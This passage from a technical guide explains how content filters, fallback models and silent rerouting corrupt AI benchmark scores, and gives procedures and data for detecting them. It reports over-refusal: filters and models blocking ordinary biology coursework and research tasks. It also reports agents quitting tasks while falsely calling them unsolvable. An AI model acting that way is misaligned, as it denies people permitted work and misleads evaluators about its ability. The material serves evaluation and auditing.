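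When a filter blocks the grader, the grader usually returns no verdict, and a carelessly written scoring script may record that as zero. The software company DataRobot handles this case in a benchmark that tests whether agents decline harmful requests. The content filter on DataRobot's gateway sometimes rejects an adversarial prompt with a 400 error. The benchmark's code treats this as a grader failure and marks the item inconclusive instead of scoring it 0.

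Setting such items aside is fairer to the agent than scoring them zero, but it can still bias the result. A detailed answer to a hazardous question is more likely to trigger the grader's filter than a vague one. In a knowledge test, most of the ungraded answers would then be good ones, and the score would be too low. In a safety test like DataRobot's, most of them would be harmful, and the agent would look safer than it is. An evaluator can check for this bias by grading these items by hand.

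Inspect lets evaluators count a block on the agent as a failure while allowing a block on the grader to pass as ordinary output. The error message gives the role of the blocked model. Inspect's standard model-graded scorers leave an item unscored when they can't read a valid verdict, so an unscored item in a model-graded test is worth checking for a block on the grader.

### What transcript reviews have found

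Structured fields don't reveal model refusals. The best evidence on how often refusals corrupt a test comes from reading transcripts, the full logs of an agent's messages, tool calls and tool outputs. *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts* (UK AISI, 2025) reviewed 6,390 transcripts of nine models from two unnamed developers, A and B. Each model had attempted each of 71 "capture the flag" tasks ten times. These tasks are security puzzles with a hidden string to find.

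About 30% of the transcripts from one model, B4, ran to around 800 messages, and 95% of the model's messages in them were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". The model usually entered this sentence into the tool for submitting flags, which it called about 60,000 times in 710 attempts, or roughly 85 times per attempt. The harness treated these submissions as wrong guesses, so the pass rate counted about a third of the attempts as failures even though the model had never tried to solve the puzzle. The pass rates still looked sensible, because newer models solved more tasks and the newest from each developer solved 55% at least once.

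A keyword search of transcripts from another model, B5, found an apology of this kind in 10% of them and a usage-policy flag from the developer in 31%. The flags are probably the closest thing in the data to the blocks in this section's table, while B4's apologies are model refusals.

UK AISI also had a language model scan individual messages from ten solved and ten unsolved tasks. It found almost no refusals by B5, probably because it read only B5's commentary, which was empty in more than three quarters of the messages. Nearly a third of B5's transcripts contained policy flags, but an evaluator who used only the scan would have seen little sign of a problem.

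The review found other faults that could be mistaken for a lack of ability. Three models often stopped partway, either saying the task was impossible or giving the user instructions instead of using their tools. Three of developer B's models included a tool call in fewer than 75% of their messages, although the setup required one in nearly all of them. Developer A's reasoning models hardly used their reasoning mode, even with the setting on high. UK AISI didn't rerun the tests with these faults fixed, so it couldn't say how many more tasks the models would have solved. It recommends checking for positive evidence that a test measured what it was meant to, and publishing the results.

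Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) turned this kind of review into a procedure in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*. Their worked example began with an unexpectedly low score on security puzzles. They read some low-scoring transcripts and found agents that called key steps "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. They then searched all the transcripts for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", but the search missed clear refusals because models phrase them differently.

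They replaced the search with a language model that read each whole transcript and assigned one of four labels: no refusal, partial refusal (the agent objects but makes real progress), indirect refusal (it avoids the task without saying so) and critical refusal (it never tries). In a check on 400 samples, this model had an F1 score of 0.998 for detecting any refusal, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms, and chose the correct label 99.0% of the time.

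Those figures slightly overstate the scanner's performance. One of the researchers wrote the labels used as the correct answers, and the team widened the definition of indirect refusal after seeing that some agents abandoned tasks by claiming they were unsolvable. The wider definition makes sense for finding suspicious failures, but an agent may also call a task unsolvable because it can't solve it. None of the four labels covers a filter's block, so an evaluator who uses this scanner on a production API should combine its labels with the stop reasons. Dubois and colleagues also warn that a scanner can itself refuse to analyse a transcript, a problem that also affects grading.

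### A procedure for classifying failures

The steps below start with the cheapest and most conclusive evidence. An evaluator can stop early for any item with a clear explanation.

1. Read the structured fields. For every request, save the status code, error code, stop or finish reason, policy category and the name of the model that answered. OpenAI's responses also show which cyber access programme applied ("standard", "daybreak_blue" or "daybreak_red"), which helps when comparing accounts. An explicit filter code proves that a filter fired. It doesn't prove that the provider meant to stop that item, or that the model would have answered it correctly. The absence of a code proves less than its presence, because software between the harness and the provider can drop it. Until 15 October 2026, for example, Inspect didn't properly report refusals from Grok and Meta models reached through one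 widely used proxy.

2. Check for empty or cut-off text. This finds candidates that the fields missed, and since late September Inspect's text-matching scorers have marked empty answers with the reason "no_response". But an empty answer alone doesn't prove a block. In the forum post *Responses API* (2026), a developer showed that reasoning models could spend their whole output allowance on hidden reasoning and return no message. Anthropic says Claude sometimes ends its turn after two or three tokens with no content, particularly after a tool result. Rerunning the item with a higher token limit tests the first explanation.

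3. Separate out rate limits and server errors. A 429 from Anthropic means the harness sent requests too quickly, and a 500 means the server failed. Neither is evidence about the item, so the harness should retry it. For other errors it should match the provider's specific code, since a 403 or a 400 can be a block or a plain mistake. The pattern over time matters too. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes returning errors and sending a warning email when an organisation repeatedly exceeds high risk thresholds. OpenAI may also suspend a whole organisation's access over cyber requests if the organisation doesn't give each end user a separate identifier. If errors start partway through a run and continue on harmless items, the account is a more likely cause than the questions.

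4. Compare timing and token counts. Zero or one output token suggests that a filter acted before the model wrote anything. Many output tokens with no visible text suggest hidden reasoning or an answer withheld after it was written. These are only hints: in Google's example of a blocked answer, the total token count equals the prompt's 38 tokens, so it doesn't show whether the model wrote anything. Delays are weaker evidence still, since OpenAI releases a delayed answer if it passes an extra check. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* adds that such a check doesn't in itself mean that OpenAI has found a violation. After many risky requests, OpenAI may temporarily check everything an account sends to GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, so even a cookery question could be slow.

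5. Rerun the item in a fresh conversation. If an empty answer comes back every time, a random fault is unlikely, but a filter and a badly built test item both remain possible. If the item goes through, the filter may have been close to its threshold, or the model may have written something different. A few clean reruns don't rule out a filter that fires only sometimes. If it fires on 30% of attempts, the chance of five clean reruns in a row is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. The evaluator should also turn off caching. Before 21 August 2026, Inspect could store a blocked response and replay it as if it were a new attempt.

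6. Run the same items on a control model, ideally one with fewer filters. If the control model answers the items normally, the questions and the harness probably work. If the tested model also returns blanks mainly on biology questions and hardly ever on history questions of similar length, a filter becomes the most likely cause. The control model's score can't stand in for the missing one, because the two models differ in ability. It may also have filters of its own: Anthropic has had classifiers that can stop a streamed answer since Claude 4.

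7. Read a sample of transcripts. Dubois and colleagues suggest choosing them across different lengths and scores, with extra attention to attempts that hit a limit and to tasks the model should have found easy. This is the best way to find model refusals, agents that quietly gave up and faults nobody thought to search for. The sample size limits the conclusion. If an evaluator reads 50 randomly chosen transcripts and finds no refusals, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Reading also can't establish whether a blocked agent would have finished its task, which takes a run without the filter.

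## When another model answers in place of the one under test

A log with no blocked answers may still contain answers from the wrong model. A fallback model's answer reaches the harness as ordinary text with an ordinary stop reason, so the evaluator has to check which model wrote each answer.

### How a fallback works

On Anthropic's API, only a safety classifier's block triggers a fallback to another model. The API returns rate-limit and server errors to the customer unchanged.

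The customer can name up to three fallback models, which the API tries in order, or use the setting "default", which lets Anthropic choose a model according to the policy category of the block. Anthropic restricts the choice, and UK AISI lists Claude Opus 4.8 as the only permitted fallback for Fable 5. Evaluators should generally name the model, because Anthropic doesn't publish the default routing for each model and may change its recommendations. Two runs a month apart could therefore use different fallbacks under the default setting.

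The API can still return a block when a fallback is turned on. Some categories have no recommended second model, and the API also returns the block if the second model is overloaded or the customer has reached its rate limit. A harness that sends hundreds of requests at once could therefore record more blocks than a slower one on the same items.

If the filter fires before the first model has written anything, the second model answers from scratch. If it fires partway through a streamed response, the second model continues from the text already written, but doesn't receive the first model's private reasoning. If the harness didn't request streaming, the API discards the partial text and the second model starts again. A long answer about a virus could therefore be written partly by Fable 5 and partly by Opus 4.8 in a harness that streams, but entirely by Opus 4.8 in one that doesn't.

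The response records all this in a field naming the model, a "fallback" marker where the handoff occurred, and a usage.iterations list with one entry per attempt. The table shows the marker and the list for a request to Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 as the fallback.

| What happened | Fallback marker | Attempts in usage.iterations |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 answered | None | No fallback entry |
| A filter fired before any output and Opus 4.8 answered | At the start | Fable 5, then a fallback entry for Opus 4.8 |
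| A filter fired during a stream and Opus 4.8 finished the answer | Between the two models' text | Fable 5, then a fallback entry for Opus 4.8 |
| An earlier turn fell back, so this one went straight to Opus 4.8 | None | Only a fallback entry for Opus 4.8 |

A fallback entry proves that the second model ran, but not that it answered. If a filter blocked that model too, the stop reason is "refusal", so the harness needs to check both the entry and the stop reason. It also shouldn't take the model's name from the first event of a stream, because a filter can fire partway through, after that event has been sent with Fable 5 as the model.

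The markers have changed since launch. Anthropic's launch-day guide for developers, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), called the retry "invisible" when a filter fired before a stream had produced any text. According to Anthropic's current documentation, such a stream now starts with a marker. The documentation's example marker includes the policy category, although UK AISI says that the API doesn't report the category when a fallback answers. An evaluator who wants to count fallbacks by subject should save the raw response.

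### Optional in the API, automatic in apps

API customers get a block unless they turn on fallback in each request. Bricken and colleagues warn that fallback can't be turned on for a whole account or session, and that code for retries or for continuing after a tool call often builds its own requests and omits the setting. Calls to subagents need the setting too. A harness that omits it from some requests would produce both blocks and fallback answers in a single run.

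Whether fallback works also depends on how the tester reaches the model. Anthropic's batch service doesn't support server-side fallback and returns an error for any item that has it turned on. Inspect, UK AISI's test harness, ignores the fallback setting and gives a warning in batch mode and on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. The same Inspect command could therefore return fallback answers through Anthropic's own API and blocked responses through Amazon's.

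When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic's own apps automatically switched blocked requests to Opus 4.8. These apps include Claude Code, a coding agent that some evaluators use as a harness. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Claude Code recorded the switch as a separate log event and not in the answer text, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model did the work. Bricken and colleagues explain that only the subagent that hits a block changes model. One finished task can therefore combine work by Opus 4.8 on the flagged part with work by Fable 5 on the rest.

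### Sticky routing

After a fallback, Anthropic's API sends later requests in the same conversation directly to the model that took over, if those requests also have fallback turned on. Anthropic calls this sticky routing. It saves customers from paying for an attempt that a filter would probably block again, since the flagged text is still in the conversation.

No filter fires on these later turns and no handoff takes place, so they carry no fallback marker. Suppose an agent takes 60 turns and a filter fires on turn 20. Opus 4.8 answers turn 20 and the remaining 40. An evaluator who searches for markers finds only one of the 41 turns Opus 4.8 answered, which make up more than two thirds of the run.

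The list of attempts gives the right count, because each of those 41 turns has a fallback entry for Opus 4.8. Inspect records a sticky turn as a fallback with an empty chain of handoffs and adds up the fallbacks for each sample. Its total is therefore safe to use, but searching the handoffs would repeat the mistake of missing sticky turns.

Anthropic describes the routing as best-effort, so Fable 5 may be tried again at any point. An evaluator shouldn't assume that the second model wrote everything after the first switch.

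Sticky routing might also affect repeated trials. The API stores a hash, a short code computed from the earlier part of the conversation, and keeps it for about an hour for the customer's whole organisation. If two trials of the same item begin with identical text, they could produce the same hash, and a block in one trial would then send the next straight to the fallback. Anthropic's documentation doesn't discuss this case. An evaluator can test for it by checking whether Fable 5 appears among the attempts on each trial's first flagged turn.

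### Agents' Last Exam

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on long professional tasks that more than 250 industry experts helped create. An agent works on a virtual computer and must produce work such as a financial workbook or machining instructions, which a script usually checks. On the public set of 152 tasks, Claude Code passed 22.0% with Fable 5 and 15.8% with Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's Codex passed 24.0% with GPT-5.5. The main results table has a single row for Claude Code with Fable 5, which doesn't show how much of the work in those runs Opus 4.8 did.

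*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that the filters affected about 35% of the tasks, many of them science tasks flagged as "cybersecurity or biology", and that Claude Code switched to Opus 4.8 partway through. It gave these pass rates:

| Tasks | Claude Code with Fable 5 | Codex with GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 did all the work | 22.8% | 23.8% |
| Opus 4.8 did some or all of it | 17.6% | Not given |
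| All tasks | 22.0% | 24.0% |

The drop from 22.8% to 17.6% does not isolate the effect of the fallback, because the two rates come from different tasks, which the filters sorted by subject. If the flagged science tasks were harder than the rest, Fable 5 would have scored lower on them even without the fallback. If they were easier, the fallback lowered the score by more than 5.2 points. Measuring its effect would require running the same weights without filters on the same flagged tasks, which takes access to Mythos 5.

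The GPT-5.5 figures allow a rough check on difficulty, assuming that 23.8% is its pass rate on the tasks Fable 5 did alone. To reach 24.0% overall, GPT-5.5 must have passed about this share of the flagged tasks:

(24.0 − 0.65 × 23.8) / 0.35 ≈ 24.4%

So the flagged tasks weren't harder for GPT-5.5, which is some reason to think that the switch to Opus 4.8 lowered the score. But the evidence is weak because the numbers are small. 35% of 152 tasks is about 53 tasks. A pass rate of 17.6% on those is about nine passes and 22.8% would be about twelve, and chance could easily produce a difference of three.

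The published figures are also slightly inconsistent. If Opus 4.8 worked on 35% of the tasks, the overall rate should be 0.65 × 22.8 + 0.35 × 17.6, or about 21.0%, not the published 22.0%. A share of about 15% would give 22.0%. Perhaps the 35% and the 17.6% refer to different sets of tasks, in which case the 17.6% may be based on only about four passes.

### Fable 5's hidden safeguard on AI development

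Anthropic's fallback identifies the model that wrote the answer. Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard that applied to people working on frontier AI development and gave no such indication.

According to *How Fable 5 Refused All 200 Questions Yet Still Ranked First*, by the AI news outlet Machine Heart, Anthropic's system card described a safeguard that detected this work and lowered the quality of the answers to about the level of Opus 4.8 without telling the user. Machine Heart says Anthropic did this by modifying the prompt and using "vector-based redirection", which is probably what researchers call steering. Steering adds a fixed list of numbers to a model's activations to push its output in a chosen direction. Fable 5 still wrote the answers, but with some of its ability suppressed.

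This is much worse for an evaluator than a block, because the response has the right model's name, an ordinary stop reason and no marker. A test of machine-learning engineering would produce a lower score, and an evaluator judging whether Fable 5 could speed up AI development would conclude that it was mediocre at the work.

Customers learned different things depending on which of Anthropic's pages they read. The launch-day guide by Bricken and colleagues told developers that the checks covered offensive cybersecurity, biology and the extraction of the model's summarised thinking, but didn't mention AI development. The system card did mention it. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the card, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic had buried the disclosure there and presented the measure purely as a matter of safety.

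The safeguard affected about 0.03% of queries and 0.1% of organisations. Mowshowitz called those rates good but argued that many more people would become suspicious, because anyone who got a strange answer about machine learning would wonder whether Anthropic had sabotaged it. This objection seems right for evaluators, because no field in the response could rule the safeguard out. People trying to evade a filter learn less if they can't tell when it fires, which is an argument for secrecy, but secrecy leaves honest testers equally unable to tell.

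Within days of the launch, after criticism from users, Anthropic announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. These cases now count as blocks in the "frontier_llm" category, so an evaluator can find them the same way as any other fallback.

### Rerouting in OpenAI's Codex

In 2026, OpenAI also sent flagged requests to a model with less cyber ability. *Cyber Safety*, its page for users of the coding agent Codex, explains that automated classifiers looked for suspicious cyber activity and routed high-risk traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic, but acknowledged that the system might sometimes flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

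OpenAI disclosed in its documentation that another model may answer a request, but it was slower to tell users when this happened to them. According to the documentation, the request logs show which model answered. Notices inside the product, however, had reached only the latest alpha version of the command-line tool. The forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* describes OpenAI's plan to add them to every version of Codex. In *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a paying user describes noticing one afternoon in February that Codex had become slower and felt different. The user turned on detailed logging and found "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11" in the model field. "Silently" was a fair description of what the user saw on the screen, although the log had the correct name.

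These checks applied mostly to accounts rather than single requests, though OpenAI said it planned to change that. After an evaluator ran security puzzles, GPT-5.2 could therefore answer a harmless programming benchmark run later from the same account. Users could regain GPT-5.3-Codex by verifying their identity through OpenAI's Trusted Access programme.

When extra safety checks slow down a response from OpenAI's GPT-5.6, ChatGPT may let the user choose to retry the request with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster but less capable model that skips those checks. The checks depend on recent activity across both ChatGPT and Codex, so work in one can affect the other.

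OpenAI's API works differently from Codex. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says the company may temporarily limit access to a model while it reviews suspicious activity. An API evaluator is therefore more likely to see errors than answers from a substitute model, and results from the API and Codex may differ.

### Statistical tests for a substituted model

All these cases depend on the provider recording the switch correctly. Researchers have also developed tests that don't rely on the provider's word, mostly out of concern that a company selling access to one model might run a cheaper one to save money. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) compares several approaches. The simplest is to ask the model what it is, but a model can be wrong about its own name, or its instructions may tell it what to answer.

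Gao and colleagues' model equality testing compares two sets of answers to the same prompts. One set comes from the API and the other from a copy of the model that the tester trusts. The test measures how similar the answers are within each set and between the sets:

D = S(API, API) + S(copy, copy) − 2 × S(API, copy)

Each S is the average similarity of a pair of answers, and D is called the squared maximum mean discrepancy. If both sets come from the same model, D should be close to zero. To check whether D could be due to chance, the tester can pool all the answers, split them at random into two new sets, recompute D, and repeat this many times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a value as large as the original, the tester concludes that the models differ.

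Suppose the trusted copy answers a question with A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, while a substitute does the reverse. Suppose also that two answers have similarity 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. If the substitute answers every request, the expected value of D is 0.68 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.32, or 0.72. If it answers only 10% of requests, the expected value falls to 0.0072, a hundredth as much, because it is proportional to the square of the substituted share.

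*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) addresses providers that replace only some answers with another model's to avoid detection. Its method uses few API requests and many answers from a local copy of the model under test. For each prompt, the tester might generate 99 answers locally, add one from the API, and rank all 100 by a score such as their probability under the local model. If the API runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. If the API's ranks cluster at one end over many prompts, this suggests that another model wrote some of the answers.

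Honest providers may run the same model with different software or settings, which slightly changes the answers, so a strict enough test would flag them all. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) designed the test in *API-TAIL* to allow for this variation. It compares the tails of the likelihood distribution, which contain answers that the expected model would rarely write. The test kept false alarms within its limit on all 26 plain honest endpoints. Detecting a 10% substitution took a few hundred requests, cents in API charges and a few minutes of GPU time.

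That would be good enough to catch many dishonest resellers of open-weight models. It helps much less with a filtered model like Fable 5, mainly because these tests need a trusted copy and Anthropic doesn't publish the weights. An evaluator could use answers collected from the API as the reference, but the test could then detect only a change from whatever the API was serving at the time. Prompts that always trigger the filter would never yield a clean Fable 5 answer to compare against. If Opus 4.8 is the suspected substitute, the evaluator can sample it directly and check whether suspicious answers resemble its output.

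Whether an audit detects a substitution also depends on its prompts. The rank-based test uses prompts that look like ordinary traffic, so that a dishonest provider can't recognise the audit and serve the right model only then. But a safety filter switches models based on the prompt's content, so an audit with cookery and history questions would find no substitution even if every virology question on the account went to a weaker model. Even in a random sample of 300 real requests, a safeguard that affects 0.03% of queries would have only about a 9% chance of affecting at least one.

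A positive result also doesn't identify the cause. The answers can differ because of a compressed version of the model, a hidden instruction in the prompt or a complete replacement. A test on hundreds of answers doesn't show which ones came from the substitute either, and an evaluator needs to know that to correct a score.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* discusses trusted execution environments as a possible way to prove which model is answering. These are protected areas of a processor that can produce a signed statement of what software is running inside them. Providers would have to adopt them, and for a system like Fable 5's, the statement would need to cover the router and any steering as well as the weights.

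## How often filters block legitimate science and security test items

Published block rates for Claude Fable 5 run from zero to nearly 100%. Its filters flagged nearly every attempt to build browser exploits in Anthropic's tests, while a security company reported no blocks on 200 secure-coding tasks. An evaluator can't apply one published rate to a new benchmark, because the rate depends on the items' subjects, the task length, the harness and the filter version. A block rate also doesn't show how many of the blocks were mistakes.

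### Which blocks are mistakes

A false positive is a block on a request that the provider didn't mean to stop, so evaluators need to know the provider's policy to identify one. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, which also covers the newer Fable 5.1, lists what the filters target. In biology, they target a large fraction of dual-use work, including virology and drug design.

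One benchmark can produce both false positives and intended blocks. Suppose a benchmark contains questions about how natural selection works and how to redesign a toxin. Blocking the first question is a mistake, but Anthropic wants the second blocked. An evaluator who reports both as false positives makes the filter look less accurate than it is.

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. These blocks fit both descriptions, and Anthropic calls them false positives too. They are the most likely to disappear when Anthropic retrains a filter, because it would prefer to allow these requests.

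### Textbook questions

The clearest evidence of mistaken blocks comes from a small independent test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*. The testers sent Fable 5 15 questions from each of eight subjects in MMLU, the multiple-choice benchmark from the 2023 Gemini tests. They sent each question in a separate run of Claude Code and asked for only the letter of the answer. Three subjects had no plausible risk, three were ordinary science subjects close to the filters' targets, and two were subjects the testers expected the filters to flag.

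| MMLU subject | Why the testers chose it | Questions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| High-school mathematics | No plausible risk | 0 of 15 |
| Philosophy | No plausible risk | 0 of 15 |
| Econometrics | No plausible risk | 0 of 15 |
| High-school biology | Harmless but close to a target | 15 of 15 |
| College chemistry | Harmless but close to a target | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | Harmless but close to a target | 8 of 15 |
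| Virology | Expected to trigger a filter | 11 of 15 |
| Computer security | Expected to trigger a filter | 0 of 15 |

The filters blocked 43 of the 120 questions, or 36%. One blocked question was about an environmental change that favours tall giraffes. Others were about what infrared spectroscopy can reveal about organic molecules and how many phases can coexist in a three-component mixture. Claude Opus 4.8, the control model, answered all 120 questions through the same program, so the questions and the program worked. Each block came with an error message about Anthropic's usage policy, so the testers didn't have to judge whether the model had refused in its own words.

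The testers call all 43 blocks false positives. This is accurate for the 32 blocks in high-school biology, college chemistry and college medicine, which are ordinary coursework. Anthropic also describes the launch filter's blocks on legitimate biology questions as false positives. The 11 virology blocks are harder to classify because virology is still one of Anthropic's targets, although the company is probably not worried about multiple-choice questions that a student might face in an exam.

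The sample is too small to give precise rates. The testers used the first 15 questions in each subject's file, which may not be typical of the rest. Even if they had chosen at random, the 95% confidence interval for 15 blocks out of 15 would extend down to 78%, and the interval for none out of 15 would extend up to 22%. The filters blocked high-school biology more often than virology, a result the testers stress, but chance would produce a gap of this size about one time in ten if the true rates were equal.

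The results also come from one client program, Claude Code, at one time. Claude Code sends its own instructions along with each question, and these could affect the filter. The testers warn that Anthropic can change the filter without changing the model. Their results are consistent with the broad filter used at launch. Anthropic aimed its August 2026 update partly at educational questions, so a new run of the same 120 questions should produce far fewer blocks in high-school biology.

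### Research tasks for agents

The August update helped professional biologists much less. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, LatchBio, a company that builds biology benchmarks for AI agents, published results from 10,552 trajectories, each the full record of one attempt at a task. Fable 5.1 refused every long-horizon task and nearly all tasks on the biosecurity and therapeutics benchmarks. On TxBench-PP, it answered 7 of 100 tasks.

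LatchBio uses "refusal" for blocks and model refusals alike, and its totals don't separate them. It does describe which subjects led to refusals:

| How often Fable 5.1 refused | Examples |
|---|---|
| Almost always | Viral escape, antimicrobial resistance, how pathogens adapt to new hosts |
| Often enough for LatchBio to single out | Interpreting disease-related changes in the human genome, predicting how genetic variants affect drug response |
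| Seldom | Writing normalisation functions, correcting for differences between batches, choosing statistical tests |
| Never | Chromatin in zebrafish, treatment differences in mice, counting genetic differences without interpreting them |

Anthropic intended many of these refusals. Its list of targets includes virology and drug design, and it advises against using Fable 5.1 for professional biology research. The refusals on human genetics are more likely to be false positives, because the help page doesn't name that subject and LatchBio sees less risk in it. LatchBio doesn't report how many refusals fall into each group, so readers can't calculate a false-positive rate from its results.

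On the biosecurity benchmarks, most refusals came almost immediately, and LatchBio infers that an input classifier caused them. On its other benchmarks, most refusals came after the agent had started its analysis. In the median case, the agent had written about 1,900 tokens and run four commands. In 40% of these late refusals, it had opened an .h5ad file, a format biologists often use for single-cell data.

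The contents of those files may have triggered the filter. Anthropic says its checks cover everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so an evaluator who looks only at the prompts before a run could badly underestimate the block rate. A file with no biology in it may also trigger a filter. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters*, which covers an older model, warned that encoded strings, hexadecimal sequences and git commit hashes (codes that identify versions of software) could cause false positives because they can resemble attempts to disguise a request. Fable 5.1's filters may have the same weakness, which would affect many programming benchmarks.

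The harness made a large difference to refusal rates. LatchBio ran its tasks in two harnesses, Claude Code and Pi, and Fable 5.1 refused more often in Pi on every benchmark. The gap was widest on SpatialBench-Verified, where it refused 49.3% of the time in Pi and 16.8% in Claude Code. The cause isn't clear. Harnesses give the model different instructions and tools, and Anthropic warns in its advice for Sonnet 4.5 that long, complicated system prompts can trigger filters. But outside biosecurity, Opus 5 refused more often in Claude Code, so neither harness consistently produces fewer refusals. Claude Code also switches to a fallback model by default, which could hide some blocks if a tester leaves that setting on.

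### Separating blocks from model refusals

Some of LatchBio's researchers had already helped build *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that counts blocks and model refusals separately. It contains 61 "Routine" tasks adapted from published research and 46 "Red-Team" tasks that conceal a hazard. One Routine task asks for peptides that bind to a cobra toxin, which resembles work on antivenom. One Red-Team task asks for help producing a protein, and only the attached sequence file shows that the protein is toxic.

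The team tested 16 combinations of model and harness, running each task three times. They identified blocks from signs specific to each provider, such as Anthropic's stop reason or a fixed sentence in OpenAI's response. A judge model then read the remaining transcripts to find model refusals. Counting both blocks and model refusals, the combinations refused between 7% and 74% of attempts at Routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of attempts at Red-Team tasks. Nearly all refused the Routine tasks, which were legitimate work, more often than the Red-Team tasks, which contained hidden threats.

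Filters caused most of these refusals. With GPT-5.5, OpenAI's filters blocked 40% of Routine attempts, and the model itself declined only 4%. The 4% figure slightly understates how often the model declines requests, because the blocked requests never reached it. It declined 4 of every 60 requests that did, or about 7%.

The block rates may also be a little low, because about 10% of the 5,136 runs produced no usable output and the team counted these as not blocked. The Routine block rate isn't a pure false-positive rate. Wintermute and colleagues say that the Routine tasks are not "perfectly safe", and that developers may reasonably draw the line in different places.

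Wintermute and colleagues think the filters react mainly to surface text. Routine tasks contain words such as "pathogen", while the team wrote the Red-Team tasks to avoid obvious warning signs. They cite a correlation of 0.91 between the refusal rates for the two kinds of task across the 16 combinations. This is fairly weak evidence, because a strict system would refuse more of both whatever it was reacting to.

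In *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, LatchBio ran six openly available classifiers on 40 Routine and 33 Red-Team tasks, with no other model involved. Llama Guard 4 flagged 22 of the 40 Routine tasks. The Routine tasks flagged most often all named a disease or hazard, such as Salmonella, malaria or Ebola, although the work was defensive or basic research. One classifier labelled a plan to control malaria through mosquito genetics as "Sexual Content".

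The commercial providers use their own filters, which may be much better than these. LatchBio ran the experiment partly because its earlier benchmark couldn't show which part of a provider's system had caused a block, since an input classifier, an output classifier and an activation probe can all produce the same message.

### BioTIER's harmless and hazardous prompts

BioTIER, a benchmark from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, covers many more models but doesn't separate blocks from model refusals in its main scores. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, tested 52 models on 542 prompts by biologists and other specialists. The prompts fall into three sets:

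| Set | Prompts | What SecureBio thinks a model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | Refuse everyone, apart from specially vetted testers |
| Biomedical dual-use research | 149 | Refuse the general public but answer verified researchers |
| Related Biology | 144 | Answer everyone |

The team sent each prompt ten times as a single message. They counted a response as a refusal if the API returned a stop reason indicating a block. For other responses, a panel of three models decided by majority vote whether the answer contained what the user had asked for. An empty response with no readable reasoning also counted as a refusal, so the totals may include a few technical faults.

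Most models answered more than 98% of the Related Biology prompts. The main exceptions were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answered 76.3%, and Claude Opus 4.7, which answered 78.7%. The prompts they wrongly refused were mostly harmless questions about subjects close to dangerous ones. Sonnet 4.6 also had the highest refusal rate on the two hazardous sets combined, at 96.4%, while DeepSeek-V3.1 had the lowest, at 5.6%.

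A filter can block more hazardous prompts without blocking many more harmless ones. Marshall and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in May 2026 and again on 2 July. Its refusal rate on the hazardous prompts rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its results on the harmless prompts changed by no more than about two percentage points. None of the refusals came from the API in May, but nearly all did in July, so Google had apparently added a filter that could distinguish the two groups of prompts fairly well.

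The other repeated tests show how quickly these figures go out of date. Between the two runs, refusal rates on the hazardous prompts fell from 67.2% to 52.3% for GPT-5.5 and from 80.2% to 68.0% for xAI's Grok 4.20, but stayed at about 95% for Claude Opus 4.8.

BioTIER's labels reflect SecureBio's policy, which may differ from a provider's. A company might answer questions about general methods in virus engineering, which SecureBio would restrict to verified researchers. A low score would then reflect a disagreement about policy rather than a faulty filter. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the model Beam a score of 64.6% on the hazardous prompts and notes that BioTIER measures refusals "under a specified policy for general users".

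### Security tasks

Intended blocks are easier to identify in security because Anthropic has published a list for its cyber filter. Blocks on ExploitBench, for example, are clearly intended, because Anthropic expects to block exploit development.

Anthropic ran ExploitBench in two versions. In one, the model made a single uninterrupted attempt, and in the other, the harness prompted it to keep trying if it stopped early. Each version included five trials on each of 41 vulnerabilities, for a total of 410 attempts. The filters flagged 407 of them (99.3%), as Anthropic intended.

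In each of the 200 tasks in another benchmark, ProgramBench, the model gets a compiled program and its documentation, and must write new source code that behaves the same way. The programs include widely used tools such as the database SQLite. Anthropic reported results for Mythos 5 but not for Fable 5, explaining that Fable 5's cyber filters block this kind of work. It therefore treats these blocks as intended, though rebuilding SQLite would harm nobody. Anthropic didn't publish a block rate, so it's unclear how often the filters block these tasks.

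The results from Terminal-Bench 2.1 are more ambiguous. The benchmark has 89 coding tasks that a model carries out by typing commands. A filter fired in 20.9% of Fable 5's trials, and Opus 4.8 finished the work. Anthropic doesn't say what the affected tasks asked for, so outsiders can't tell how many of the blocks were intended. The 20.9% figure also predates the stricter cyber filter of 1 July.

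In another security test, Endor Labs, a software security company, gave Fable 5 a set of 200 secure-coding tasks and saw no safety refusals. This fits Anthropic's policy, which lists secure coding as a benign use. If the tasks were a random sample of such work, the true block rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. A count of refusals could also miss any fallbacks.

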